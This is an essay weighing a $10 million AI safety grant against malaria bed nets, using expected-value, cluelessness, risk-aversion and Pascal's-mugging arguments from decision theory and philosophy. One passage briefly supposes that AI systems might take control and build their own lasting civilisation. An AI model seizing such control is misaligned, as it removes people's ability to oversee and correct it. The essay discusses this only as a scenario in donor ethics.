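If someone cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. A world that survives has an expected value of v/r, counting the century it has just come through. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, because humanity would face the same danger again in the next.

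Under Thorstad's formula, the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters makes little difference to the grant's value. The experts' median for extinction from all causes was 6%, of which AI made up half. The superforecasters' was 1%, of which AI made up 38%. If these are risks per century and each century holds ten billion lives, a grant that removes 0.001% of the AI risk is worth about 50,000 lives on the experts' figures and 38,000 on the superforecasters'. The superforecasters think AI is much less dangerous, but their lower total risk also implies a much longer expected future to protect, which nearly offsets the difference.

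Both results are far below 30 million, but still around 20 times what the nets achieve. Thorstad's model is a strong objection to the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but if research works as well as the donor has assumed, the model doesn't show that the nets are better. Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk could still be quite valuable.

The objection weakens the pathogen proposal more. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reworks the calculation by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. In one of their models, saving a year of life cost $18 to $50, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and that the spending would lower biological risk in every century. Thorstad counts the benefit in this century only and includes the other dangers that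 could still end humanity. At a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. At 1%, it is $1,800 to $5,000, still far more than the charities' $100.

He makes a related point about claims that tiny cuts in risk are worth millions of lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. This calculation treats survival as a single event. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century, and a grant made today can do little about the risk in most of those centuries.

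### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad's conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries and q in every later one. A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q.

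The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and cannot exceed one century. The second is the gain afterwards, which can be huge if q is small. Thorstad calculates that cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if there are two dangerous centuries and the risk in each later one is 0.1%. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety. Similarly, someone with a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend has good reason to spend money on surviving until Monday, but might do better to enjoy the time left if the danger lasted all year.

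Thorstad considers several reasons to expect safety soon and finds them weak. Humanity may become wiser, but he sees no sign that it will do so fast enough to cut risk many times over. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but the technology that makes them rich may also create new dangers. Settlers on Mars would survive an asteroid that hit the Earth, but perhaps not a hostile superintelligence. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger, for example under a single authority able to control all other risks. That possibility is probably the most important one for a donor considering AI research.

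Defenders reply that nobody can be confident the danger will last. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad on an effective altruism forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. This uncertainty favours the grant. If the donor sees just a 10% chance that two dangerous centuries will be followed by a risk of only 0.01% in each later century, the cut is worth about 16 centuries on Thorstad's figures, compared with a tenth of a century in his constant-risk model.

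The same response argues that even a constant risk might be much lower than 0.1% a year. Suppose a donor finds annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible. Humanity's chance of surviving another 10,000 years is about 0.005% at the higher risk and 37% at the lower, for an average of 18%. A constant risk of about 0.017% a year would give the same 18% chance, so the lower estimate largely determines the long-run average.

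Thorstad's broader complaint is about evidence. In *David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, he praised effective altruists for their work on global health and described the turn to longtermism as a move towards causes with less evidence behind them. He is right, since nobody has evidence about the 300th century comparable to a trial of bed nets. But the assumption that risk will stay constant for hundreds of centuries is also a claim about the far future, and critics have no better evidence for it than defenders have for a lasting fall in risk.

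### How many people there will be

Greaves and MacAskill's figures describe how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support. Thorstad objects that a donor can learn little from them about how many people will live. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries they have had fewer than two for decades. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a disaster.

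The table gives the value of the $10 million AI grant in expected lives under each view of the future. The nets prevent 2,000 deaths under every view.

| What the donor counts | Experts' figures | Superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 2,460 | 310 |
| The same, plus 30 billion future births | 11,500 | 1,450 |
| Ten billion lives a century at constant risk | 50,000 | 38,000 |
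| 10¹⁴ future lives | 30 million | 3.8 million |

If there are 30 billion future births, the donor's choice again depends on which forecasters to believe. The comparison also slightly understates the benefit of the nets, because children saved from malaria may have descendants too.

Fertility could recover if groups with large families keep growing or technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly even in the most fertile groups, and that washing machines and disposable nappies have not stopped the decline. But he concedes that populations of digital minds might grow much faster than human ones. A donor who thinks there is even a 1% chance of a future with 10¹⁴ lives should expect a trillion lives from that possibility alone, more than 30 times the demographers' total. The projections therefore weaken the case for the grant only if the donor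 is very confident in them.

### Whether the effect will last

Tarsney approaches the problem through persistence. Someone may succeed in changing the future, only for a later event to wipe out the difference. He compares $1 million spent on humanity's survival with $1 million spent on child health, which he estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. As Thorstad restates it, the expected value of the first option is

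p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ × n(st)) × e⁻ʳᵗ dt.

Here p is the increase in the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which people begin to settle other stars. Each year the Earth provides 6 billion years of healthy life (vₑ), and each settled star provides 300 million (vₛ). The number of stars within reach, n(st), grows as settlers travel outwards at speed s for t years. The last term, e⁻ʳᵗ, is the chance that the reduction in risk still makes a difference after t years, if each year there is a chance of about r that something erases that difference, such as an extinction that would have happened anyway.

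Tarsney uses his lowest estimate of p, 2 in 100 trillion, and assumes settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light. The long-term option then does better if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. At that rate, the chance that the effect persists halves about every 5,000 years. Thorstad replies that settlers would spend perhaps a thousand years building up each new colony before moving on. This would slow them to 0.5% of the speed of light and lower the threshold to about 0.15% a century.

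The hypothetical donor assumes a far larger p. At 3% risk, $1 million cuts the probability of extinction by 3 in 100 million. If that full cut lasted through the first thousand years, the long-term option would be better even without space settlement, as long as r was below 1.8% a year. At 0.38% risk, r would have to be below about 0.23% a year. The donor therefore has more reason to question how much the grant would achieve than how fast people could reach other stars.

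Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism is robust if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it rests on minuscule chances of enormous payoffs.

### Whether the future will be good

Preventing extinction has this extra value only if the lives that follow are good on balance. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that we may have no idea whether they will be. Forecasts of economies, populations and politics become unreliable within decades, but the case for the far future depends on average welfare over millions of years. If every possible utopia is matched by an equally likely dystopia, they cancel out, and the expected value of humanity's long-term survival is zero. The donor would then count only people alive today, and the estimate would return to 2,460 or 310 lives.

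This result depends on good and bad futures being almost equally likely. Suppose the future is good with probability g, and otherwise equally bad. Its expected value is then 2g − 1 times the value of a certainly good future. With 10¹⁴ future lives and the superforecasters' figure, the AI grant does as much good as the nets when g is about 50.02%. The preprint's similar calculation for biosecurity gives 50.1%. Doubt matters much more if the future is small. With 30 billion future births and the superforecasters' figure, the grant does less good than the nets even if g is 100%.

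A credence of exactly 50% is hard to defend when people live longer and more comfortably than they used to. Tarsney also notes that political experts' forecasts in a well-known study got worse with time but stayed significantly better than chance. MacAskill argues that people sometimes help others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake, which should make a good future more likely. Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept this in *On the prospects of longtermism*, but reply that harming is easier than helping, so people who pursue their own interests will tend to harm others in the process. None of this is strong evidence about the world in a million years, and some philosophers doubt that the donor can give g any particular value.

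In a separate reply about AI, Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI systems might take control and build a lasting civilisation of their own, and that work to make this civilisation better would be valuable even if the future was bad on the whole. *Axiological Cluelessness* accepts this but suggests that changing a civilisation's course may be harder than helping people now. A donor who doubts that the future will be good on the whole has a reason to prefer research on what aims AI systems acquire over work that only makes human survival more likely.

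## How far to trust a very rough estimate

On the AI experts' figures, the AI grant saves somewhat more lives in expectation than the nets. But trials and household surveys support much of the estimate for nets, while the estimate for the grant depends on a guess about how much risk the research would remove. A donor who just picks the larger number ignores this difference in evidence.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, called this a mistake in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared it to choosing a restaurant, where most people would trust 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than three averaging 5, because the three could easily be a fluke. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate added ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 points, the site's average, to every beer's real ones, so a beer with three perfect reviews scored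 3.97 and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70. Karnofsky thought donors should similarly pull estimates of cost-effectiveness towards what is normal for charities unless the evidence is strong.

### Pulling an estimate towards the average

To do this, the donor needs a prior, which is a belief about how good such projects usually are before seeing any estimate for this one. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, so that about two-thirds of projects lie within s of the mean. An analyst then produces an estimate x, whose error has a standard deviation of e. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. The donor should expect the project to be worth

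(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²).

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, in which the less certain of the two counts for less.

Suppose the average project does 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. If an analyst estimates that a project is worth 10, with an error of 1, the estimate and the prior of 1 get equal weight, and the adjusted value is (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. If the estimate for a second project is 1,000, with an error of 100, the estimate gets a ten-thousandth of the prior's weight. The adjusted value is (1 + 0.1) / 1.0001, or about 1.1, which is much lower than the first project's even though the original estimate was a hundred times higher.

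The second result is odd, because an error of 100 means the analyst is almost certain that the true value lies between 700 and 1,300. The formula gives a value far below that range because the prior is a bell curve, whose thin tails make extreme values almost impossible. Under this prior, the chance that a project is worth even 10 is only about one in 10¹⁹, so even a very improbable mistake by the analyst is more likely than an exceptional project.

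Thin-tailed distributions, such as the normal, fit height better than wealth, since many people are a thousand times as rich as the average person but nobody is ten times as tall. If the value of charities is distributed like wealth, it has heavy tails, and a donor should expect a few charities to be enormously better than the rest. Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates but denied that a normal prior fits cases like existential risk. He also pointed out that some health programmes save more money than they cost, which makes their cost-effectiveness in effect infinite, while others do harm.

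The formula can allow for larger differences if the donor applies it to the logarithms of the values. Suppose the typical project is worth 1 and a standard deviation is a factor of ten. An estimate of 1,000 that is accurate to within about 10% then falls only to about 990. If the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the adjusted median is about 32. The expected value is higher, about 120, because the project might be much better than the median.

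Karnofsky replied that most of his argument didn't depend on the shape of the prior. He was right that some discount remains, since 120 is far below 1,000, but 120 is also far above 1.1. The donor has to compare how often projects are truly exceptional with how often analysts make exceptional mistakes. Suppose one project in 1,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 1. Analysts give every exceptional project a score of 1,000, but they also mistakenly give that score to one ordinary project in 100. Among 100,000 projects, 100 deserve the score and 999 get it by mistake. A project with that score is worth about 92 on average, roughly an eleventh of the estimate.

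The same discount would put the AI grant far behind the nets on the experts' figures, but not on Anna's. She estimates that the grant would cut the risk by four in a million, which is worth 32,800 lives among people alive today, and an eleventh of that is still about 3,000. These rates of success and error are invented, though, and nobody has real ones for AI safety grants. BeerAdvocate can calculate its average from millions of reviews, whereas a donor doesn't know whether to compare the grant with other AI research, with all scientific research or with all charity.

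Karnofsky accepted that he couldn't state the right prior. He thought people did better by using their general experience of how often ambitious plans work, and by trusting a conclusion more when several unrelated arguments supported it. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* adds that someone who adjusts a probability for doubt, then uses it like any other, ignores how shaky the reasoning behind it is. This approach favours nets when the choice is close. It also makes the donor's decision harder for others to check. Karnofsky acknowledged this when he warned that gut feelings can hide what people want to believe.

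Amodei preferred to ask whether people understood a future danger well enough to counter it, rather than make a detailed calculation. He wrote in the same discussion that if they understood a danger such as advanced biological warfare that well, paying to counter it would obviously be worthwhile, and if they didn't, there was nothing yet to fund. He doubted that he would ever face a practical choice between a charity for existential risks and one for poverty. The donor now faces that choice, but Amodei's question is still a good one to ask about each proposal, because it is easier to judge whether researchers know how to test an AI system than to estimate what share of extinction risk the tests would remove.

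### The option that looks best

Rough estimates cause another problem when a donor compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, because overestimated projects are more likely to be picked. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose ten projects each do exactly 1 unit of good. Analysts have measured five of them almost perfectly and estimated the other five with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 units. One of the rough estimates will rank first unless all five are too low, and the chance of that is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The highest rough estimate will average about 12.6 units. A donor who picks the project with the highest score will therefore nearly always choose a roughly estimated one, and will on average expect it to do more than twelve times as much good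 as it does.

Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that donors can fall for the optimizer's curse without writing down any numbers, by comparing informal impressions of several groups and overrating the one that looks best. The curse may partly explain why Coefficient Giving rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell did, while the two nearly agreed about GiveWell's health grants. A funder tends to choose the grants it overrates, and it can overrate policy work and research more than programmes backed by good trials.

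If every estimate is equally rough and all the projects are of the same kind, correcting for the optimizer's curse lowers all the scores but leaves their order unchanged. The correction can change the order when a donor compares different kinds of projects, such as bed nets and AI research. The donor can reduce the problem by choosing a project, then asking someone who hasn't seen the original estimate to make a new one. The new estimate will still be rough, but the donor won't have selected it for being high.

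### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Doubt about an estimate can also strengthen the case for worrying about a danger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered scientific reports that give a disaster a minute probability. Such a report gives the probability of the disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

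P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The second part of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all the risk in the reader's estimate comes from the possibility of a flawed argument.

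One in 1,000 looks like an optimistic estimate of how often serious mistakes occur. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they examined all of them as closely as the best journals do. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

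Particle colliders are a harder test of the formula. These machines smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and some people feared that one might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

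The argument that the collider was safe relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but no one would be around to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this mistake when the collider had already been running for five years. They corrected the argument and found a risk of less than one in a trillion a year. The error had therefore not hidden any danger, but a reader of the original report could not have known that.

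Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole. They supposed for illustration that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that meant the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and asked for more analysis.

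The physicists had partly addressed this concern with three arguments, each of which mattered only if the previous ones failed. They expected any black hole to evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, but then black holes made naturally by cosmic rays would already have posed the same danger. Even if both arguments were wrong, a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Extra arguments help most when they rely on different assumptions, because one mistake is then less likely to undermine them all.

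Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, which runs the collider, objected that "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything", according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord answered that the method was only for experiments that could threaten humanity's existence, but this doesn't fully meet the objection, because someone can claim that any activity threatens humanity. The 2008 paper has a better reply. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A threat model gives a reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other.

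*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something is far greater than that. Less extreme figures can also be alarming. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the physicist Adrian Kent recalls that colleagues resisted his point that even a risk capped at two in 100,000 could mean around 100,000 expected deaths.

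The donor can apply the same formula to forecasts. Suppose the donor sees only a 1% chance that Ord's 3.3% for engineered pathogens is right, and otherwise accepts the superforecasters' 0.01%. The combined risk is then about 0.043%, more than four times the superforecasters' estimate. Doubt has much less effect on the AI experts' 3%, and it could move that figure in either direction.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

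Suppose a stranger asks the donor for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if the donor refuses. The donor doesn't believe the threat, but however small a probability they assign to it, the stranger can name a number of victims so large that paying has the higher expected value. This problem is called Pascal's mugging, a name Kent credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

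Assuming that the stranger's claim is 99.99% likely to be false doesn't protect a donor, because the stranger can multiply the number of victims by 10,000. Karnofsky argued that donors should discount larger claims more heavily. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the stranger's claim implies that paying is worth X, with an error also equal to X. The formula gives an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so a bigger threat gives the donor less reason to pay. But this solution needs the thin-tailed prior that Ord rejected.

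Others have asked whether the fault lies in maximising expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. She accepts, and he keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

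Each swap looked like a good deal, but together they were a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness means that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any certain benefit, however good the benefit and however tiny the chance.
- Timidity means that at some point a person may turn down any increase in a gain, however large, to avoid a very slight fall in its probability.
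- Non-transitivity means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Maximising expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson calls nearly the same feature fanaticism, and defends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Someone could avoid it by saying that the value of happy lives has an upper limit, so that extra lives matter less as the total approaches the limit. But whether a gamble today is worthwhile could then depend on how many people were happy in ancient Egypt, which the donor can't change. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to make choices that they know they would reject if they learned more.

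Ignoring any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, can make the value of the same research depend on how many people pay for it. At the experts' 3%, the donor's $10 million has a three in 10 million chance of preventing extinction, so the donor would ignore that chance. Ten such donors would all do the same, but one person giving the full $100 million would have a three in a million chance and would take it into account.

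### Whether the donor's chances are tiny

Critics sometimes dismiss all concern about existential risks as Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is true of the disaster itself. A 3% chance of extinction is about the chance of throwing a double six, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260. If these estimates are roughly right, a government deciding how to regulate AI isn't facing a case of Pascal's mugging.

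The donor's chance of changing the outcome is much smaller. Under the assumptions used so far, it is about one in 3 million using the experts' figures and one in 26 million using the superforecasters'. People do act on chances this small. Most drivers in the United States wear a seat belt, even though the risk of dying on a ten-mile journey is very roughly one in 10 million. But putting on a seat belt takes almost no effort, and someone who makes thousands of journeys faces a much larger total risk.

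Most nets, like most seat belts, never prevent a death. GiveWell's figures for Uganda imply that only about one net in 1,200 does, but a donor can buy so many that together they are very likely to prevent at least one. Grants for AI safety don't add up in the same way, because they all aim to prevent the same event. Even the full $10 billion of research would have only a 0.03% chance of preventing extinction.

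This doesn't make the AI grant fanatical. If the donor counts only people alive today, the grant needs about a one in 4 million chance of success to match the nets, so a somewhat more pessimistic view of the research is enough to reject it. If the donor counts 10¹⁴ future lives, a chance of one in 50 billion would be enough to match them. Nobody can tell a project with that chance from one with no chance, or from one that makes extinction slightly more likely. Kent suggests that before acting on such a product of probability and impact, people should find a defensible lower limit for the probability and an upper limit for the impact, then look for other dangers that score as highly. Most proposals would lack a defensible lower limit for the probability.

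### Donors who dislike risk

A donor who feels uneasy about a 99.99997% chance of achieving nothing may simply be averse to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which this can be rational. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, and the better one has probability p. Buchak values the action at

worse outcome + R(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

The function R describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the person maximizes expected value. If R(p) = p¹·⁵, the person is moderately risk-averse, and regards a 50% chance of saving 100 lives as about as good as saving 35 for certain. Each life still counts in full, which would not be true if value had an upper limit.

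Aversion to risk can count for or against the AI grant. A donor who wants to avoid wasting the money may apply the formula to the lives that the grant itself saves, while one who wants to avoid a terrible outcome for the world may apply it to the number of people who survive. The table shows both calculations, using R(p) = p¹·⁵ and counting only people alive today.

| What the donor wants to avoid | AI grant, experts' figures | AI grant, superforecasters' figures | Nets |
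|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain expected value) | 2,460 | 310 | 2,000 |
| Achieving nothing | 1.3 | 0.06 | 2,000 |
| A terrible outcome for the world | 3,600 | 470 | 2,000 |

A donor who hates to waste money should prefer buying nets by a huge margin. A donor who fears for the world should value the AI grant about 50% more than before, because it makes the worst outcome less likely. The second attitude seems more appropriate for someone who aims to help other people, since it makes no difference to those people which donor helped them.

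The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reached a more disturbing result by including the far future. In his model, humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of a billion blissful years and a one in 10 million chance of a billion years of misery. He assumes the misery would be as bad as the bliss would be good. Expected value strongly favours preventing extinction, because the good future is a hundred times more likely than the bad one. But with R(p) = p¹·⁵, the good future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the bad one about 15 in 100 million. On these assumptions, a moderately risk-averse person should think it better to hasten a painless end to humanity than to prevent one.

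Pettigrew also argued that the conclusion might apply even to people who don't mind risk. He thinks a climber roped to seven others should turn back if three of them would rather do that than risk serious injury. Likewise, he thinks people choosing on behalf of future generations should give extra weight to those who would dislike the risk. Pettigrew did not recommend that anyone act on this argument. He said he didn't know what the overall conclusion should be, and hoped the argument would make people think harder about risk.

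Some readers replied that the conclusion counts against Buchak's theory, which owes much of its appeal to matching how ordinary people feel about risk. Few people would want to end humanity to avoid a one in 10 million chance of a dreadful future. Pettigrew answered that expected value also has implications that most people find strange when the numbers are this large. Others objected that a billion years of misery is much less likely than he assumed, and he agreed that the result was fairly sensitive to this probability. The result also reverses, at this level of risk aversion, if art, knowledge and other achievements make the good future more than about two and a half times as valuable as its happiness alone would make it. A donor has no good evidence for any of these numbers, and Pettigrew's result is at least as fragile as the estimates it challenges.

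## When a donor cannot tell whether a grant helps or harms

So far the donor has counted almost only the deaths that nets prevent and the extinction risk that research removes. The $10 million will have many other effects, most of which nobody will ever trace back to it. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that hidden effects are a serious problem for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. An action's effects continue for as long as history does, but people can foresee only the earliest ones. If most of the good and harm comes later, someone who wants the best consequences seems to have no idea what to do.

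*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates this with a story from Passau, Germany. Max Tremmel, a priest there, said that his predecessor at the cathedral, Johann Kühberger, had as a child saved another boy from drowning in the Danube. According to Kühberger, the boy was Adolf Hitler. If the story is true, millions of people might have been spared had Kühberger not rescued him. They might also have been spared if any of the smaller choices that led to the rescue had been different, including those that brought Kühberger's parents together.

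Kühberger was still right to save the boy. A participant in Tremlett's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an online discussion thread, pointed out that only a handful of the billions of children who have ever lived had both the wish and the opportunity to commit genocide. Someone who sees a child drowning has no reason to expect that child to be one of them. The donor likewise already knows that any grant could turn out terribly, but this matters to the choice between grants only if there is some reason to expect one grant's hidden effects to be worse than another's.

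### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, a person has no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be better than those of another. Suppose someone helps an old woman across a road. A driver who stops for them gets home a few seconds later, and he and his wife conceive a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. That child could become a tyrant or a great doctor. But refusing to help would also affect who is born, and nothing suggests that either choice is more likely to produce a tyrant. Greaves thinks people can treat such possibilities as cancelling out and decide based on the woman's safety.

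Complex cluelessness is having reasons on both sides of a question and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is bed nets, which could increase the population because more children survive or reduce it because parents have fewer children. Mogensen found that lower birth rates fully offset the lives saved in some studies but only partly in others. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so it is hard to say which are right.

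Even a donor who knew that nets increase the population would not know whether this was good. More people put more strain on wildlife and natural resources. They also produce more inventions, which may cure diseases or make wars more destructive. Jim Buhler, another participant in the discussion thread, added that people who survive will eat farmed animals, and that the animals' suffering might outweigh the benefit to the people. None of these arguments is absurd, and each favours a particular side, so they don't cancel out as they do in the old woman's case.

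In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) argued that these effects matter more than the ones GiveWell measures. Saving a child adds about 60 years of life. A change in the population could continue through thousands of generations, and it would be surprising if its effects added up to less than 60 years. Greaves welcomed GiveWell's efforts to count more effects. Its 2012 analysis of nets counted little except deaths among young children, and by 2020 it also included stillbirths, illness and the mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. But the analysis still left out almost everything that would happen after the next generation. Someone could guess at all those effects and add them up, but Greaves said she would be deeply uncomfortable relying on the answer.

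### Beliefs without a single probability

Suppose an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a red ball is 1/3, but the probability of drawing a black one could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the evidence doesn't favour any number in that range. Some philosophers think a reasonable person's belief about drawing a black ball should be represented by the whole set of probabilities from 0 to 2/3, which they call an imprecise credence. Mogensen thinks beliefs about the long-run effects of nets should be imprecise too.

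An option then has many expected values, one for each probability in the set, so the donor can no longer just pick the option with the highest one. One alternative, the maximality rule, excludes an option only if another has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. If nets do better than research on some probabilities and worse on others, the donor may choose either. Other rules for such cases have different faults, and Mogensen claims only that maximality is too plausible to dismiss.

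He applies it to a seemingly easy choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for children with critical illnesses. In 2013 it made Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, Batman's sidekick for a day in San Francisco, as thousands of people cheered. The average wish costs about $7,500, so $10 million would pay for about 1,300 wishes. The Against Malaria Foundation could use the same money to prevent about 2,000 deaths by providing bed nets. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that people who want to do the most good will choose the nets, because saving a life is better than granting a wish.

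Mogensen replies that it is better only if everything else is equal. The table shows how small a difference elsewhere would reverse the result. It assumes 10¹⁴ future lives and, for simplicity, that the wishes save nobody. The changes in extinction risk are invented.

| Effect of choosing nets over wishes on extinction risk | Deaths prevented now | Future lives gained or lost in expectation | Total |
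|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 in 10 billion | 2,000 | +10,000 | +12,000 |
| No change | 2,000 | 0 | +2,000 |
| Rises by 1 in 10 billion | 2,000 | −10,000 | −8,000 |

Nets are better on two of the rows and wishes are better on the third. Under the maximality rule, a donor who can't rule out any of the rows and cares only about total consequences need not prefer nets. This doesn't mean the two charities are equally good. If they were, saving one more life would make nets the better choice, but saving another hundred would still leave the total in the third row far below zero.

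Trials of bed nets therefore can't settle this comparison, because they provide evidence for the second column of the table and the disagreement is about the third. Even if a perfect trial showed that nets save twice as many children as GiveWell thinks, the last total would rise only to −6,000. A donor who chose nets for their measured effect would be relying on a small part of the total. This doesn't make the AI grant a better choice, since Mogensen doubts there is good evidence that projects aimed at the far future succeed.

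The result depends on how many people are yet to be born. If the number is only 30 billion, nets would have to raise extinction risk by about 1 in 19 million to cancel out the 2,000 lives they save. On the superforecasters' figures, the AI grant would lower the risk by less than that, and it is hard to believe that bed nets affect extinction risk more than research meant to reduce it. A donor who doubts that the future will be vast therefore has less reason to worry that nets might raise extinction risk, but their effects on farmed animals and the next few generations would remain a concern.

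Mogensen admits that he can't prove a reasonable donor's beliefs must be spread widely enough to include the third row. He relies on an intuition he thinks most people share. He is inclined to believe that the usual advice to choose nets is correct, but he doesn't know of a theory of choice that supports it while also giving full weight to the far future and accounting for how little anyone knows.

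One commenter in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum discussion of the paper, objected that similar reasoning seems to apply to choices about one's own interests, yet "I will not be wandering blindly into the road outside my hotel room". The objection is fair, but the harm from walking into traffic is large compared with anything else the decision is likely to do to that person's life, whereas the 2,000 lives are small compared with the future of humanity.

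### The argument from unawareness

Mogensen's donor can name the outcome that matters, human extinction, and struggles only to say how likely it is. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that the real situation is worse, because people haven't thought of some of the outcomes their actions could have and can describe others only vaguely. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness. The description "AI systems take over", for example, covers many different futures, some far better than others.

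His argument is about impartial grounds for acting, which count everyone's welfare equally, and it has three premises. The first, which he calls normative, is that people are justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds only if they have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to consider every possible consequence, would find that act better. The second, which is conceptual, is that people who understand the consequences of two acts too vaguely have no grounds for expecting the idealised self to favour either act or to find them equal. The third, which is empirical, is that people's understanding of the total consequences is that vague for any two acts. It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds.

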